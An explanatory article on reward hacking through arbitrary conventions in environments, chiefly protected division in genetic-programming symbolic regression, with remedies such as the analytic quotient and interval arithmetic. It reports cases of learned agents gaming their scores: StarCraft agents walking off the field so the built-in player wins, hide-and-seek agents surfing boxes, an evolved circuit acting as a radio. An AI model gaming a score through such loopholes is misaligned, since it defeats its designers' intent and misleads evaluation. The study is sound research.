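# How learned policies exploit arbitrary conventions in the basic operations of their environments

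## Basic operations, default values and the optimisers that search over them

Optimisers in machine learning work on code that stands in for a task, such as a simulator, a library of mathematical functions or a suite of tests. The people who write that code have to decide how it handles many cases that have no bearing on the task, for example what a formula returns when it divides by zero, or what happens when a simulated robot drives into a wall. Human users seldom meet these cases, but an optimiser may meet them thousands of times in one run. If one of these choices happens to raise the score, training can produce a solution that depends on it and can fail wherever the choice is different. This is a narrow kind of reward hacking, which means obtaining reward in an effective but unintended way. Unlike most other kinds, it does not require a fault in the code.

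### Terms

A primitive is a basic operation that an environment or a programming language offers, such as division, a tool call, or the calculation of the force between two simulated bodies in contact. Many primitives are partial functions, which have no defined output for some inputs. For example, 1 divided by 0 is undefined because no number multiplied by 0 gives 1. A mathematician can leave it undefined, but a machine will do something when a program divides by 0, so someone has to choose what. That choice is a convention, meaning a designer's decision about how a primitive behaves in some case, which could have been different and carries no information about the task.

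Conventions are common and legitimate. In *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, Paulson (2021) recalls his shock on finding that Donald Knuth took 0⁰ to be 1 in *The Art of Computer Programming*. Paulson had been taught that the expression was undefined. Knuth's definition simplified his work and could not conflict with anyone else's, because the usual practice gave 0⁰ no meaning. Designers of robot-control problems are just as free to choose. In many of these problems, a command to move forward does nothing when the robot faces a wall, though the designer could equally have ended the trial or subtracted points.

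Some search methods require a convention for operations that would otherwise be undefined. Genetic programming starts from random programs or formulas, scores them, and builds each new generation by copying good candidates, swapping pieces between them and mutating them. It is commonly used for symbolic regression, which searches for the form of a formula that fits data as well as its coefficients. Because any piece may be placed inside any other, Koza (1994), in *Genetic programming as a means for programming computers by natural selection*, requires every primitive to be well defined for any value that another primitive or an input may pass to it. This property is called closure. Ordinary division lacks it because division by zero is undefined, so Koza used a protected operator, which returns a fixed value where the ordinary one is undefined. His protected logarithm returns 0 for an argument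 of 0 and otherwise takes the logarithm of the absolute value, so −5 and 5 give the same result.

A policy is whatever training produces to choose actions or outputs, whether a neural network, an evolved formula or a language model acting as an agent. The evaluator is the code that runs and scores a candidate solution. A policy operates off-distribution when its inputs or conditions differ from those in training.

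### What one divided by zero returns

Four widely used systems give four different results for the same expression.

| System | Result of 1/0 | What the choice achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Koza's genetic programming | 1 | Every evolved formula runs to the end |
| mathlib, the main mathematics library of the proof assistant Lean | 0 | Many algebraic laws need no exception for zero |
| Floating-point arithmetic under the IEEE 754 standard | infinity | The calculation continues, and the unusual value stays visible |
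| Python | an exception | The program stops unless the programmer has planned for the case |

Defining x/0 as 0 looks the strangest to most people, but there is a good reason for it. Paulson explains that in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and its relatives, this convention makes the law (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z hold for every z, although x/x = 1 still requires x to be nonzero. Lean users call such a filler output a "junk value" (Lean community, *Zulip Chat Archive*, 2023).

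Python's choice is the most cautious of the four. PyTamaro's *ZeroDivisionError*, a page of teaching documentation, shows that Python raises an error when zero is the divisor in either ordinary division or a remainder operation. A contributor to the Python mailing list (2020) pointed out that Python also raises it for floating-point numbers, where the IEEE standard returns infinity by default. The same calculation can therefore stop or continue depending on which layer of software handles the zero.

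Even within genetic programming, designers disagree about what division by zero should return. Koza's protected division returns 1, while the version in the source code of HeuristicLab, an optimisation package, returns 0. Under Koza's convention, the formula x/x equals 1 everywhere. Under HeuristicLab's, it equals 0 when x is zero and 1 otherwise, so an evolved formula could use it to detect zeros. In gplearn, a Python library for symbolic regression, protected division returns 1 whenever the divisor lies within 0.001 of zero, so the value of 1/x drops from nearly 1,000 to 1 as x falls past 0.001. A user objected that this threshold was rather high. The maintainer replied, in the GitHub discussion *Improve closure by returning more reasonable values*, that the number had been "a bit of hand wringer at the time" and that he had wanted a value that would not make the output explode.

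Each of these answers is a convention chosen for a particular purpose. Wayne, in *divide by zero*, warns that a definition good for a theorem prover may be a poor one for a programming language. The same caution applies to an optimiser's environment, where the convention usually exists only to keep the run from crashing.

### When a convention becomes exploitable

Most conventions do no harm. One becomes exploitable when three conditions hold together:

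1. The optimiser can reach the case: some policy within its search triggers it.
2. Reaching the case raises the score.
3. The case behaves differently, or does not arise, where the policy will be used.

Let *f* be a basic operation with domain *D*. The environment computes *f*(*x*) when *x* lies in *D* and *c*(*x*) when it does not, where *c* is the convention. Let *J*(π, *c*) be the score of policy π under that convention. If π never sends *f* an input outside *D*, then *J*(π, *c*) is the same for every choice of *c*, given the same random seed. So if changing *c* alone changes the score, the policy depends on the convention. An unchanged score does not show that the policy stays inside *D*, because inputs outside *D* may happen not to affect the score. If *c*′ is whatever happens in actual use, the score lost through the dependence is *J*(π, *c*) − *J*(π, *c*′).

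An exploiting policy meets the requirement that the score rise if it beats the candidates the search has found so far, even if it does worse than the solution the designer had in mind. Early in training those candidates are bad, so the requirement is easy to meet.

A close example comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark of small battles in the game StarCraft II in which a separate learned agent controls each unit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine learning results, includes Jakob Foerster's account of the first experiments that used no extra rewards for intermediate progress. Rewards were climbing, and the team took this for progress. When they watched the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the simulator's "field of control", at which point the software handed the units over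 to the game's built-in computer player, which was fairly competent and won battles.

The agents could walk across the boundary, which handed control of their units to the built-in player. This helped because the built-in player fought better than a half-trained team, but the researchers wanted learned agents to command the units. The benchmark's designers then changed the boundary logic so that the built-in player no longer took over, and walking off the field lost this advantage.

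When the third condition doesn't hold, relying on a convention can be sound. A proof may use x/0 = 0 because the resulting theorem is about the same division operator. The theorem misleads only readers who take it to be about ordinary division.

The third condition also covers failures that involve no convention. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller for the video game Doom entirely inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The controller discovered ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing and could put out fireballs as they formed. These movements have no such effect in the real game. The flaw was a modelling error rather than a convention, because no designer had chosen it, but the loss came about in the same way, since a high score depended on something that existed only in training.

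### Why search reaches cases that people do not

Optimisers find these conventions partly because they test so many candidates. In one demonstration, Koza set genetic programming to recover the relation between the price level, the money supply and national output from 80 quarters of American data. The search was tiny by later standards, but with 500 formulas per generation and up to 51 generations, a run could produce 25,500 candidates, some of them copies, and require about two million evaluations.

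The kind of candidate matters as much as the number. A random generator will eventually produce formulas that an economist would never write, such as one that divides by the money supply minus itself. Koza's starting population for a different problem, in Boolean logic, contained an expression that joined an input to its own negation with AND, and so was always false. The arithmetic counterpart is *x* − *x*, which recombination can place under a division sign as readily as anywhere else. A person who noticed the resulting zero would correct the formula, but selection depends only on the score, so a formula that gains from the default value survives on the same terms as one that gains from a real regularity in the data.

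Koza suggests thinking of the test inputs as the "environment" to which the population must adapt. The default values of the primitives are as much a part of that environment as the test inputs.

Dharna and colleagues argue that designers tend to assume a model will approach a task roughly as a person would, and so leave constraints implicit. Human players supply the missing constraints from common sense, physical intuition and familiarity with the game, but a learned agent is bound only by the constraints that the code enforces.

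More capable search makes the problem worse. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) observed in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind essay, that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the task's specification, where a weaker algorithm would miss it and settle for something nearer the intended solution. A convention that was harmless under one optimiser may therefore become exploitable under a stronger one, even if the environment has not changed.

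### Reward flaws, bugs and conventions

Accounts of reward hacking often fail to distinguish between a flawed reward, a bug, and a documented convention that works as its designer intended, even though these require different remedies.

With a flawed reward, the environment behaves correctly but the score measures the wrong thing. The StarCraft benchmark also has an example of this. In a version with denser feedback, its designers rewarded agents for damaging an enemy's hit points or shields. Units of one race, the Protoss, regenerate their shields, so the agents learned to leave them alive, let the shields recover and damage them again, collecting reward on each cycle. Shield regeneration is a proper rule of StarCraft that the agents would face in any real match, so the error was in rewarding damage instead of victory.

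A bug is a departure from what the programmer meant the code to do. In a hide-and-seek game that Baker and colleagues built on the MuJoCo physics engine, the hiding team learned to exploit one. They pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through a wall meant to block it and the seekers could no longer use the ramp.

The seekers in the same game learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. Dharna and colleagues also list this as a bug, but it seems more like a convention. According to the explanation they quote from Baker and colleagues, the movement rule let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they stood on the ground. A programmer had to decide when an agent could push itself, and chose a simple rule. A search for errors in the code would have found the ramp problem but not the surfing, because the code for movement worked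 as designed.

*AI Finds A Way* sorts reward hacking into two broad categories. In the first, the reward signal is flawed, and the agent scores highly through behaviour that the scoring rules allow but the underlying goal does not. In the second, the learning environment is too loosely constrained, and the agent gets past the challenge through "glitches, omissions, or unintended interactions". Designers fix a flawed reward by changing what they reward, and a loose environment by changing the environment. The paper calls the distinction fuzzy. It comments that the StarCraft handover would have counted as exploitation of the reward if the benchmark's designers had penalised agents whenever the built-in player took over, instead of changing the boundary logic.

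Conventions in primitives belong mostly with the loosely constrained environments, as unintended interactions. The fit is imperfect because a default value for division is a deliberate choice, often documented in the manual, rather than a glitch or an omission. Conventions in the evaluator belong with the flawed rewards. If a scoring script counts a missing test result as a pass, for example, the arbitrary choice is part of the score itself. This two-way classification shows a designer where to make the repair. It is less useful for finding the problem, because an auditor who looks for faulty rewards and broken code can overlook a convention that is neither.

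### Failures of abstraction

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues addressed the objection that simulator quirks are only a laboratory nuisance because the real world contains no simulator. One of their examples was a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argued that the underlying problem was a "failure of abstraction" rather than the bug itself, because the designers had based the task on incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics. On this view, specifying a task includes choosing the training environment as well as the reward, and a false belief about either one misspecifies the task.

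Their analogy was a system that optimises road traffic. Its designers might assume that the traffic-routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, but a sufficiently clever agent might find some. Designers seldom write down such assumptions, which more often concern details that never occurred to them. The essay predicted more of these assumptions as tasks became too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

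The traffic system was hypothetical, but a similar failure had already occurred in hardware. In 2002 Bird and Layzell reported using an evolutionary algorithm to try to connect real transistors into an oscillator with a target frequency of 25 kHz. Dharna and colleagues recount that one circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its output fluctuating rapidly. Evolution had produced a radio receiver. The tracks of the circuit board served as an antenna, and the circuit amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, without which it would have had nothing to amplify. These signals were steady enough over the 2-millisecond sampling period to satisfy the scoring function. The scoring function was partly at fault, since it rewarded any output that looked stable over that period. The failure also depended on the false assumption that the circuit on the board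 was the whole system, even though the experiment involved no simulator.

The argument needs qualifying for conventions, because a policy that relies on a simulator's default value fails outside the simulator, where the default no longer applies. The traffic agent would exploit a weakness in the deployed system itself, so its trick would keep working and cause harm by succeeding. Both policies exploit a detail the designer overlooked, but a trial outside the training environment would expose the simulator policy through its poor performance, while the traffic agent could pass the same trial with a high score.

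## How protected division lets symbolic regression fit without learning

Exploitable conventions are easiest to study in symbolic regression, because the trained policy is a readable formula and the convention is usually one line of code. A researcher can change that line, score the same formula again and see how much of its accuracy depended on the convention.

### Building and scoring a formula

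Genetic programming stores each formula as a tree whose leaves are input variables and constants. Every other node is a primitive that takes the values of the branches below it as arguments, so the program computes a formula from the leaves up to the root. Crossover makes new formulas by replacing a branch of one tree with a branch from another, and mutation does so by replacing a branch with a new random one.

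Suppose the data come from x² + x + 1, sampled at 21 evenly spaced points from −1.0 to 1.0, and the score is the sum of absolute errors, so lower is better. The line x + 1 scores 7.7 and the constant 2 scores 17.98. A mutation that replaces the 2 with x/x improves the score to 11.0 under Koza's protected division, which makes x/x equal 1 at x = 0, one of the sample points. If division by zero returned 0 instead, the same formula would score 12.0.

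Without a default result for division by zero, floating-point arithmetic turns 0/0 into NaN. The NaN passes through every later addition and multiplication into the total error, so the system has no number to rank the formula by. *Interval Arithmetic and Interval-Aware Operators for Genetic Programming* (Dick, 2017) describes protected operators as by far the most common way to keep such results from corrupting the operations that use them.

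Koza protected the power operator as well as division and the logarithm. His version takes the absolute value of the base, because a negative number raised to a fractional power may have no real value. This also changes results that were already well defined, such as (−2)³, which becomes 8 instead of −8. Raising 0 to a negative power still causes a division by zero.

Later systems handled the same undefined inputs differently. *Guidelines for defining benchmark problems in Genetic Programming*, by Nicolau, Agapitos and colleagues, uses a logarithm that returns its argument unchanged when it is zero or negative, and a square root that does the same for negative numbers. In *Understanding Grammatical Evolution*, by Nicolau and Agapitos, the square root uses the absolute value instead. The square root of −4 is therefore −4 in the first and 2 in the second, though Nicolau and Agapitos worked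 on both. Their protected division returns 1 when the divisor is less than 0.00001. As printed, that rule also covers every negative divisor, although the code presumably tested the divisor's absolute value.

### An equality test made from division

This constructed example shows what Koza's rule makes possible. Let pdiv(a, b) be a/b, except that it equals 1 when b = 0. Then pdiv(0, x − c) equals 1 when x = c and 0 otherwise, because 0 divided by any nonzero number is 0. The expression therefore tests whether x equals c using only subtraction and protected division.

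Take three data points: (1, 2), (2, 5) and (3, 1). The formula

2·pdiv(0, x − 1) + 5·pdiv(0, x − 2) + 1·pdiv(0, x − 3)

fits them perfectly. At x = 1 the first term contributes 2 and the others contribute nothing, and the remaining points work in the same way. At x = 1.5 no test succeeds, and the formula predicts 0. It is a lookup table written as algebra. Its predictions depend on what the system does when the divisor is zero or close to it:

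| Convention | x = 1 | x = 1.0005 | x = 1.5 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return 1 at exactly zero (Koza) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Return 1 within 0.001 of zero (gplearn) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Return 0 (HeuristicLab) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return NaN for 0/0 (IEEE 754) | NaN | 0 | 0 | NaN | NaN |

Under the third convention the formula is zero everywhere, so its whole fit came from the default value. Keeping Koza's division when applying the formula to new data would not help, because the default applies only when a new input exactly equals an old one, which almost never happens for most measured quantities.

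The method works for any number of points with distinct inputs. Each point needs a term with seven nodes, and additions join the terms, so *n* points need 8*n* − 1 nodes. Twenty points would need 159 nodes, which could fit in a tree eight levels deep. One problem in Dick's experiments had 20 training points, and the experiments allowed trees up to 17 levels deep, so the depth limit alone would not exclude such a formula.

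Choosing a different default does not remove the loophole. With a default of 0, the expression 1 − pdiv(x − c, x − c) equals 1 at x = c and 0 elsewhere, so it performs the same test. Under Koza's default, that expression is zero everywhere. More generally, for any constant default *k* and any different constant *m*, pdiv(*m*·b, b) equals *k* when b is zero and *m* otherwise, which is enough to detect a zero. Changing the default breaks the formulas that relied on the old one, but the search can build new ones.

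Selection can also reward a formula for memorizing a single point, without a full lookup table. Suppose a formula is roughly right but falls short by 3 at x = 2. Adding 3·pdiv(0, x − 2) removes that error without changing any other training prediction. Under the exact-zero rule, the added term is 0 at every other input, so it does almost no harm outside the training data either. But because the error no longer counts against the formula's score, it no longer pushes the search to find whatever the formula was missing.

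This is hard for the search because the test succeeds only if the constant *c* exactly equals a training input. Dick's system drew its constants at random between −5 and 5, and a random decimal will practically never equal a measured value. Benchmarks with inputs on a regular grid are more vulnerable. In Pagie-1, one of the problems in *Understanding Grammatical Evolution*, the training inputs run from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.4, and the available constants run from 0.0 to 9.9 in steps of 0.1, so every positive training input is an available constant, apart from rounding.

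### How a threshold widens the spikes

A threshold rule makes the constants easier to find. In gplearn, pdiv(0, x − 1) equals 1 for every x between 0.999 and 1.001, so the test succeeds across an interval 0.002 wide instead of at a single point. If constants are drawn uniformly from a range 10 wide, about one in 5,000 would be close enough to a given training input in that range for the test to succeed.

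Multiplying the divisor by a small number widens the strip further. The divisor in pdiv(0, 0.0025·(x − 1)) stays within 0.001 of zero whenever x is within 0.4 of 1, so the expression equals 1 for x from 0.6 to 1.4 and 0 elsewhere. About 8% of random constants from the same range would give a strip containing the training input. Scaling does not widen the strip under the exact-zero rule, because multiplying a nonzero divisor by 0.0025 does not make it zero.

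If all three terms in the example use this factor, the formula predicts 2 around x = 1, 5 around x = 2 and 1 around x = 3, with gaps in between. It resembles a crude nearest-neighbour predictor, which gives a new input the output of the closest known input. It could do reasonably well on held-out data if the true relation were smooth and the training points dense. But it would still have learned no relation between x and the output, and would predict 0 beyond the last strip.

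In the gplearn discussion on GitHub, the maintainer explained that he had taken the threshold of 0.001 from the sample code of a genetic programming textbook. He assumed that its writers would not spread anything unreasonable, and nobody had questioned the number until then. The threshold limits very large outputs, as he intended, because a quotient computed with a divisor larger than 0.001 can be at most 1,000 times its numerator. However, the default also replaces the calculation over a wider range of inputs than it would with a smaller threshold.

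### What evolved formulas show

Dick writes that "the very nature of GP is to exploit this behaviour", meaning that genetic programming finds formulas that use the built-in exceptions to fit training data and then generalise poorly. His clearest evolved example is a little different. The target was x₁ raised to the power x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Each of 100 runs trained on 20 random points, and a grid of 10,000 points served as the test. Several runs, some with protected operators and some without, arrived at or very near this formula:

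exp(log(x₁)·x₂)

It is correct everywhere except at x₁ = 0, where the ordinary logarithm is undefined. No training point in those runs had x₁ = 0.

Koza's logarithm defines log(0) as 0, so the formula gives exp(0) = 1 along that edge, but the right answer is 0 whenever x₂ is positive. A convention chosen to keep programs running therefore produces a wrong prediction. The formula won because it was almost exactly right, not because of the convention. That edge was the one place the training data did not cover, so the convention could not raise the formula's score, and the second of the three conditions for exploitation is not met.

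Dick analysed the structure of the evolved models only for this problem, so the experiment does not show how often formulas succeed by exploiting the default value of protected division. The equality test shows that a search could find such formulas, and the comparisons below show that protected operators make predictions worse, but neither shows how much of this loss of accuracy comes from formulas like the lookup table.

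### A pole between two training points

Protected division also does not prevent poles, which occur with ordinary division too. A pole is a point where a formula's value grows without limit because a divisor approaches zero. If a pole lies between two training points, it may be undetectable from the training score.

The term 0.001/(x − 0.55) equals −0.02 at x = 0.5 and +0.02 at x = 0.6. If these are the training points, and the rest of the formula is 0.02 too high at 0.5 and 0.02 too low at 0.6, the term cancels both errors. Selection then favours it, even though it adds 10 at x = 0.5501.

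Koza's rule doesn't apply here because the divisor is 0.0001, not zero. Rockett, Kaszubowski Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *d(Tree)-by-dx*, note that the huge values returned for tiny nonzero divisors were the main reason for the analytic quotient, a smooth substitute for division that Rockett had helped to design. In gplearn the same divisor falls inside the threshold, so the term adds 1 instead of 10. The wide threshold helps by capping this pole, but it also widens the range of inputs that pass the equality test.

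A participant in the gplearn discussion proposed dropping the protected operators and assigning an infinite error during scoring to any formula that produced NaN. This would eliminate the lookup table, since 0/0 occurs at every one of its training points. The pole would survive, because it produces ordinary numbers at every training point and would not receive the infinite error.

Dick's experiment supports the view that removing protection is not enough. On the power problem, 82 of 100 runs with unprotected operators failed to find a meaningful solution. The runs with protected operators could not handle the problem properly either.

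In 2004, Valigiani, Fonlupt and Collet tested improvements to genetic programming on a real-world ocean-colour problem. They found that formulas evolved without interval arithmetic, which checks the range of values each operation can receive, may give wrong values outside the training data.

### How badly the formulas can fail

Nicolau, Agapitos and colleagues measured how severe such failures can be. They ran two systems 100 times on each version of 21 target functions and tested the results on 50,000 unseen points. One system was standard tree-based genetic programming. The other was grammatical evolution, which uses a list of integers to choose the grammar rules that generate a formula. Both used protected division, logarithm and square root, along with exponential, sine and hyperbolic tangent functions.

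The first target was a smooth, hump-shaped function whose divisor never falls below 1.2, so any pole in an evolved formula came from the search. The table below shows how the results for tree-based genetic programming without added noise changed with the number of training points. Errors are mean squared errors, and the last column is the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

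| Training points | Reduction in training error | Median test error | Interquartile range of test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59% | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 60% | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 69% | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 81% | 0.023 | 19.679 |

The runs with the least data improved most on their training scores. Since a squared error cannot be negative, the last interquartile range means that about a quarter of the formulas had a test error of at least 19.68. Ignoring the inputs and always predicting the average of the training outputs gave an error of 0.013, so the formulas in that quarter had errors more than 1,500 times as large. 2% of the formulas returned infinity for at least one test point.

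Few training points leave wide gaps between them, and a pole can sit in a gap without affecting the score. This is consistent with the table, but the experiment included no alternative to protected division, so its results don't show how much of the damage division caused. The exponential function can also produce enormous outputs. The search method mattered too. With the same primitives and the same 50 points, grammatical evolution had a median error of 0.012 and an interquartile range of only 0.007.

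### Comparing the operators directly

Isolating the operators' effect requires changing the set of primitives while holding the rest of the system fixed. Nicolau and Agapitos (2018) examined this effect in a two-page conference paper, *On the effect of function set to the generalisation of symbolic regression*. Their full study, published in 2021, covered 43 symbolic regression problems with very large test sets. It again used both tree-based genetic programming and grammatical evolution, and the findings agreed across the two methods.

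They concluded that Koza's protected division and protected exponentiation harm generalisation and that practitioners should avoid them. On average, the analytic quotient performed about as well as the sine function, and using the two together improved both training fit and predictions on new data. This conclusion about protected operators does not cover the protected logarithm, although the study built on earlier work about all three. This may be because a logarithm's magnitude grows very slowly as its input approaches zero. At an input of 10⁻¹⁰, the logarithm is about −23, while the reciprocal is ten billion.

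The study also tested the usual defence against overfitting, which is to hold back some of the training data as a validation set and keep the formula that performs best on it. Moderately sized validation sets did not change the conclusion about the protected operators.

The pole example suggests why. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The term 0.001/(x − 0.55) exceeds 1 in size only within 0.001 of the pole, a strip covering 0.2% of the range. A validation set of 100 random points has an 82% chance of missing the strip, but about 100 of 50,000 test points would fall inside it. A few of those will be very close to the pole, and squaring their large errors makes them count far more in the average. The expected squared error of a formula with such a pole is infinite, so the measured average tends to keep rising as the test set grows.

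A validation set would detect the lookup table from the constructed example much more reliably. The table predicts 0 at nearly every new input, so even a small sample would reveal the failure. The finding about validation sets is therefore easier to explain by hidden poles than by memorised points, though the widened strips of a threshold rule might also pass a small check.

Other groups had reached similar conclusions about division. *Improving Model-based Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression of Small Expressions* (2019) adopted the analytic quotient, citing work by Ni and colleagues in which the quotient helped generalisation and protected division did not. *SGP-DT* (2020), which describes a method that evolves a model in stages, warns that the asymptotes introduced by protected division often promote overfitting. The method adds minimum and maximum functions as a safer source of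 abrupt changes, but it keeps protected division among its primitives.

### The case for protected operators

One good reason to keep protected division is that it guarantees every formula a score while adding only one comparison per division. Another is that division is useful to the search. Rockett and colleagues observe that some systems omit it, but that the ability to divide a quantity into parts seems to make formulas more expressive.

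Many divisions by zero are harmless as well. Nicolau and Agapitos point out that a search can produce x² as x/(1/x), which it may find almost as easily as x·x. At x = 0 the inner division is undefined. Koza's rule sets it to 1, so the outer division gives 0/1 = 0, which is correct. A system that rejected every formula containing a division by zero would discard this one.

In *Interaction-Transformation Evolutionary Algorithm for Symbolic Regression*, de Franca and Aldeia (2019) argue that protection can slow the search, although it saves problematic formulas from being discarded outright. A large part of a tree may produce an evaluation error, which the system replaces with a constant. For example, pdiv(A, x − x) equals 1 whatever the branch A contains, so crossover and mutation can waste many generations rewriting A without changing the score. Their algorithm limits formulas to sums of separate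 terms, which lets it drop an invalid term and keep the rest.

Participants in the gplearn discussion disagreed over what to do with ordinary trees. One objected that giving undefined formulas the worst possible score is much the same as deleting them, along with any useful branches they contain. He preferred a penalty that left them a small chance of reproducing. The proposer replied that numerical instability is a serious defect in a model, and that a system can preserve diversity in other ways, such as keeping every formula that no other formula beats on both error and complexity.

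In Dick's experiments on the power problem, protected and unprotected runs both reduced their training error faster than runs that gave the lowest possible fitness to any formula that failed an interval check. Rejecting those formulas effectively shrank the population available for selection. The protected runs avoided that loss, but their formulas generalised worse on the test grid than the interval-checked ones.

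## Smooth operators and interval arithmetic in place of protected division

Researchers have tried two main replacements for protected division. The first is the analytic quotient, a smooth function that resembles division but has no default value that a formula could use and no poles of its own. The second keeps ordinary division, and researchers use interval arithmetic to check whether any divisor in a formula could reach zero before they score it.

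### A smooth substitute for division

Ni, Drieberg and Rockett proposed the first replacement in *The use of an analytic quotient operator in genetic programming* (2013). Their operator is

AQ(a, b) = a/√(1 + b²)

The square root is never less than 1, so the result never exceeds a in magnitude, and no value of b needs special treatment.

| a | b | a/b | AQ(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
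| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.90 |
| 6 | −3 | −2 | 1.90 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 60 | 5.97 |
| 6 | 0 | undefined | 6 |

The equality test built from protected division stops working because AQ(0, x − c) is 0 everywhere. With AQ, the term 0.001/(x − 0.55) loses its pole and never exceeds 0.001, which is too small to cancel the training errors that led to its selection.

A formula can still memorise a point. The expression AQ(1, 1000·(x − 2)) equals 1 at x = 2 and falls to about 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, so a formula can use it to correct a single training error. The damage is limited because the spike is never taller than its numerator and fades smoothly on both sides.

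The drawback is that the operator isn't division. AQ(x, x) does not equal 1, and the results for small divisors are far from the true quotient. As Rockett and colleagues note, for large divisors it approaches a/|b|, so it loses the divisor's sign. A search can recover the sign with AQ(a·b, b·b), which gives −1.99 for a = 6 and b = −3, but this takes extra nodes. If the law behind the data is a plain ratio, the search will usually find only an approximation.

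Ni's *Enhancement of Model Generalisation in Multiobjective Genetic Programming* (2013) compared the analytic quotient with protected and unprotected division on six target functions. Each comparison used 100 noisy training sets, 100,000 test points and four versions of genetic programming. The analytic quotient had the lowest average test error in every case, although the formulas that used it were larger.

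For these averages, Ni took the formula with the lowest test error from each final population, which a practitioner could not do without knowing the test answers. The contrast also held among formulas chosen by training error. Those with the analytic quotient had consistently low test errors, while many with protected division had very large ones. One formula with protected division passed close to its training points but had a huge spike between them, so searches do produce the hidden poles described earlier.

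With unprotected division, many formulas evaluated to NaN. Any comparison with NaN is false, which disrupted the ranking of candidates, so Ni gave these formulas a very poor score.

The most extreme average errors came from runs that did not penalise formula size. Ni infers that a smaller formula is less likely to contain a discontinuity. Ni also tried replacing the 1 under the square root with other constants. Smaller constants made the errors resemble those of ordinary division, while larger constants made the results more consistent but worse on average.

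HeuristicLab now offers the analytic quotient as an alternative to protected division. *Fast and Efficient Local Search for Genetic Programming Based Loss Function Learning* (Raymond, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the analytic quotient to evolve loss functions, the error measures that guide the training of other models. The paper keeps a protected logarithm, ln(|x| + ε), where ε is a small constant. The logarithm's value at zero is ln ε, so it still depends on an arbitrary choice, although division no longer does.

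### Checking every divisor in advance

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Given the lowest and highest value of each input, it applies simple rules to compute the range at each node of the tree, up to the root.

| Operation | Resulting range |
|---|---|
| [a, b] + [c, d] | [a + c, b + d] |
| [a, b] − [c, d] | [a − d, b − c] |
| [a, b] × [c, d] | from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd |
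| [a, b] ÷ [c, d], if [c, d] excludes 0 | from the smallest to the largest of a/c, a/d, b/c and b/d |
| log [a, b], if a is above 0 | [log a, log b] |

The division rule follows from the multiplication rule, because dividing by t is the same as multiplying by 1/t. If t runs from c to d without crossing zero, 1/t falls from 1/c to 1/d, so its range is [1/d, 1/c]. Multiplying [a, b] by that range gives the four quotients in the table.

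Take x/(y + 0.5), where x and y both lie in [0, 1]. The divisor lies in [0.5, 1.5]. The four quotients are 0/0.5, 0/1.5, 1/0.5 and 1/1.5, so the result lies in [0, 2] and the formula passes. (Dick uses the same example, but his paper prints the division rule with the wrong letters. Taken literally, it would put the upper limit at 0.5.)

The expression 0/(x − 2) is the core of the equality test. For x in [1, 3], its divisor lies in [−1, 1], which includes zero, so the check rejects it whatever default the system uses for division by zero. The check also rejects 0.001/(x − 0.55) for x in [0, 1], even if no training or validation point falls near the pole.

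Each rule produces a range that contains every value the operation can take. If all the divisions and logarithms in a tree pass, no input inside the supplied ranges can make any of them undefined or send the output to infinity. The output can still be very large. For example, 1/(x + 0.0001) passes on [0, 1] with an upper limit of 10,000.

A rejection proves much less, because the rules treat each appearance of a variable as if it could vary independently. If x lies in [−1, 1], the rule for subtraction puts x − x in [−2, 2], although the answer is always 0. *Robust Symbolic Regression with Affine Arithmetic* (Pennachin, Looks and de Vasconcelos, 2010) gives a more troublesome example, 1/(1 + x·x) with x in [−2, 2]. The rules give x·x the range [−4, 4] and the divisor the range [−3, 5], which includes 0, so the check rejects a formula that has no pole. Adding a separate squaring operation,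 whose rule excludes negative results, solves this particular case.

### Keeping track of repeated variables

Pennachin and colleagues reduced these false alarms with affine arithmetic, which represents each quantity as a central value plus multiples of unknown numbers between −1 and 1. An input x in [−1, 1] becomes ε₁, while an input in [1, 3] would become 2 + ε₁. Each input has its own symbol, used wherever that input appears, so x − x becomes ε₁ − ε₁, which is 0, and (x + y) − y simplifies to x.

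Addition and subtraction work exactly, but multiplication produces products of symbols, which the notation cannot hold. The simple method in the paper replaces all such products with one new symbol, large enough to cover any value they could take. This loses information. If x and y both lie in [2, 8], then x = 5 + 3ε₁ and y = 5 + 3ε₂, and the method gives

x·y = 25 + 15ε₁ + 15ε₂ + 9ε₃

This allows values as low as −14, but the true minimum is 4, which interval arithmetic finds. Affine arithmetic alone would therefore needlessly reject log(x·y). Pennachin and colleagues avoid this by calculating both ranges and keeping the tighter limits.

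They report that with affine arithmetic they could drop the squaring operation without a significant effect on their results, whereas with interval arithmetic they needed it on several problems. The multiplication method above doesn't explain this by itself, because for x in [−2, 2] it writes x as 2ε₁ and gives x·x the range [−4, 4], the same as interval arithmetic.

### How much the checks improve predictions

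Keijzer (2003), in *Improving Symbolic Regression with Interval Arithmetic and Linear Scaling*, introduced the interval check to genetic programming and reported improvements on 15 problems. He added linear scaling at the same time. Before scoring a formula, linear scaling multiplies its output by one constant and adds another, both chosen to fit the target best. If the target is 100x² + 7, the candidate x² gets a perfect score, and the search doesn't have to find the 100 or the 7.

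Pennachin and colleagues repeated the 15 problems with 150 runs for each of four systems. The baseline used Koza's protected operators. A second system used interval arithmetic to reject formulas that might have poles, and a third used affine arithmetic for the same purpose. The fourth, the full affine system, also rejected formulas whose outputs could fall too far from the training outputs.

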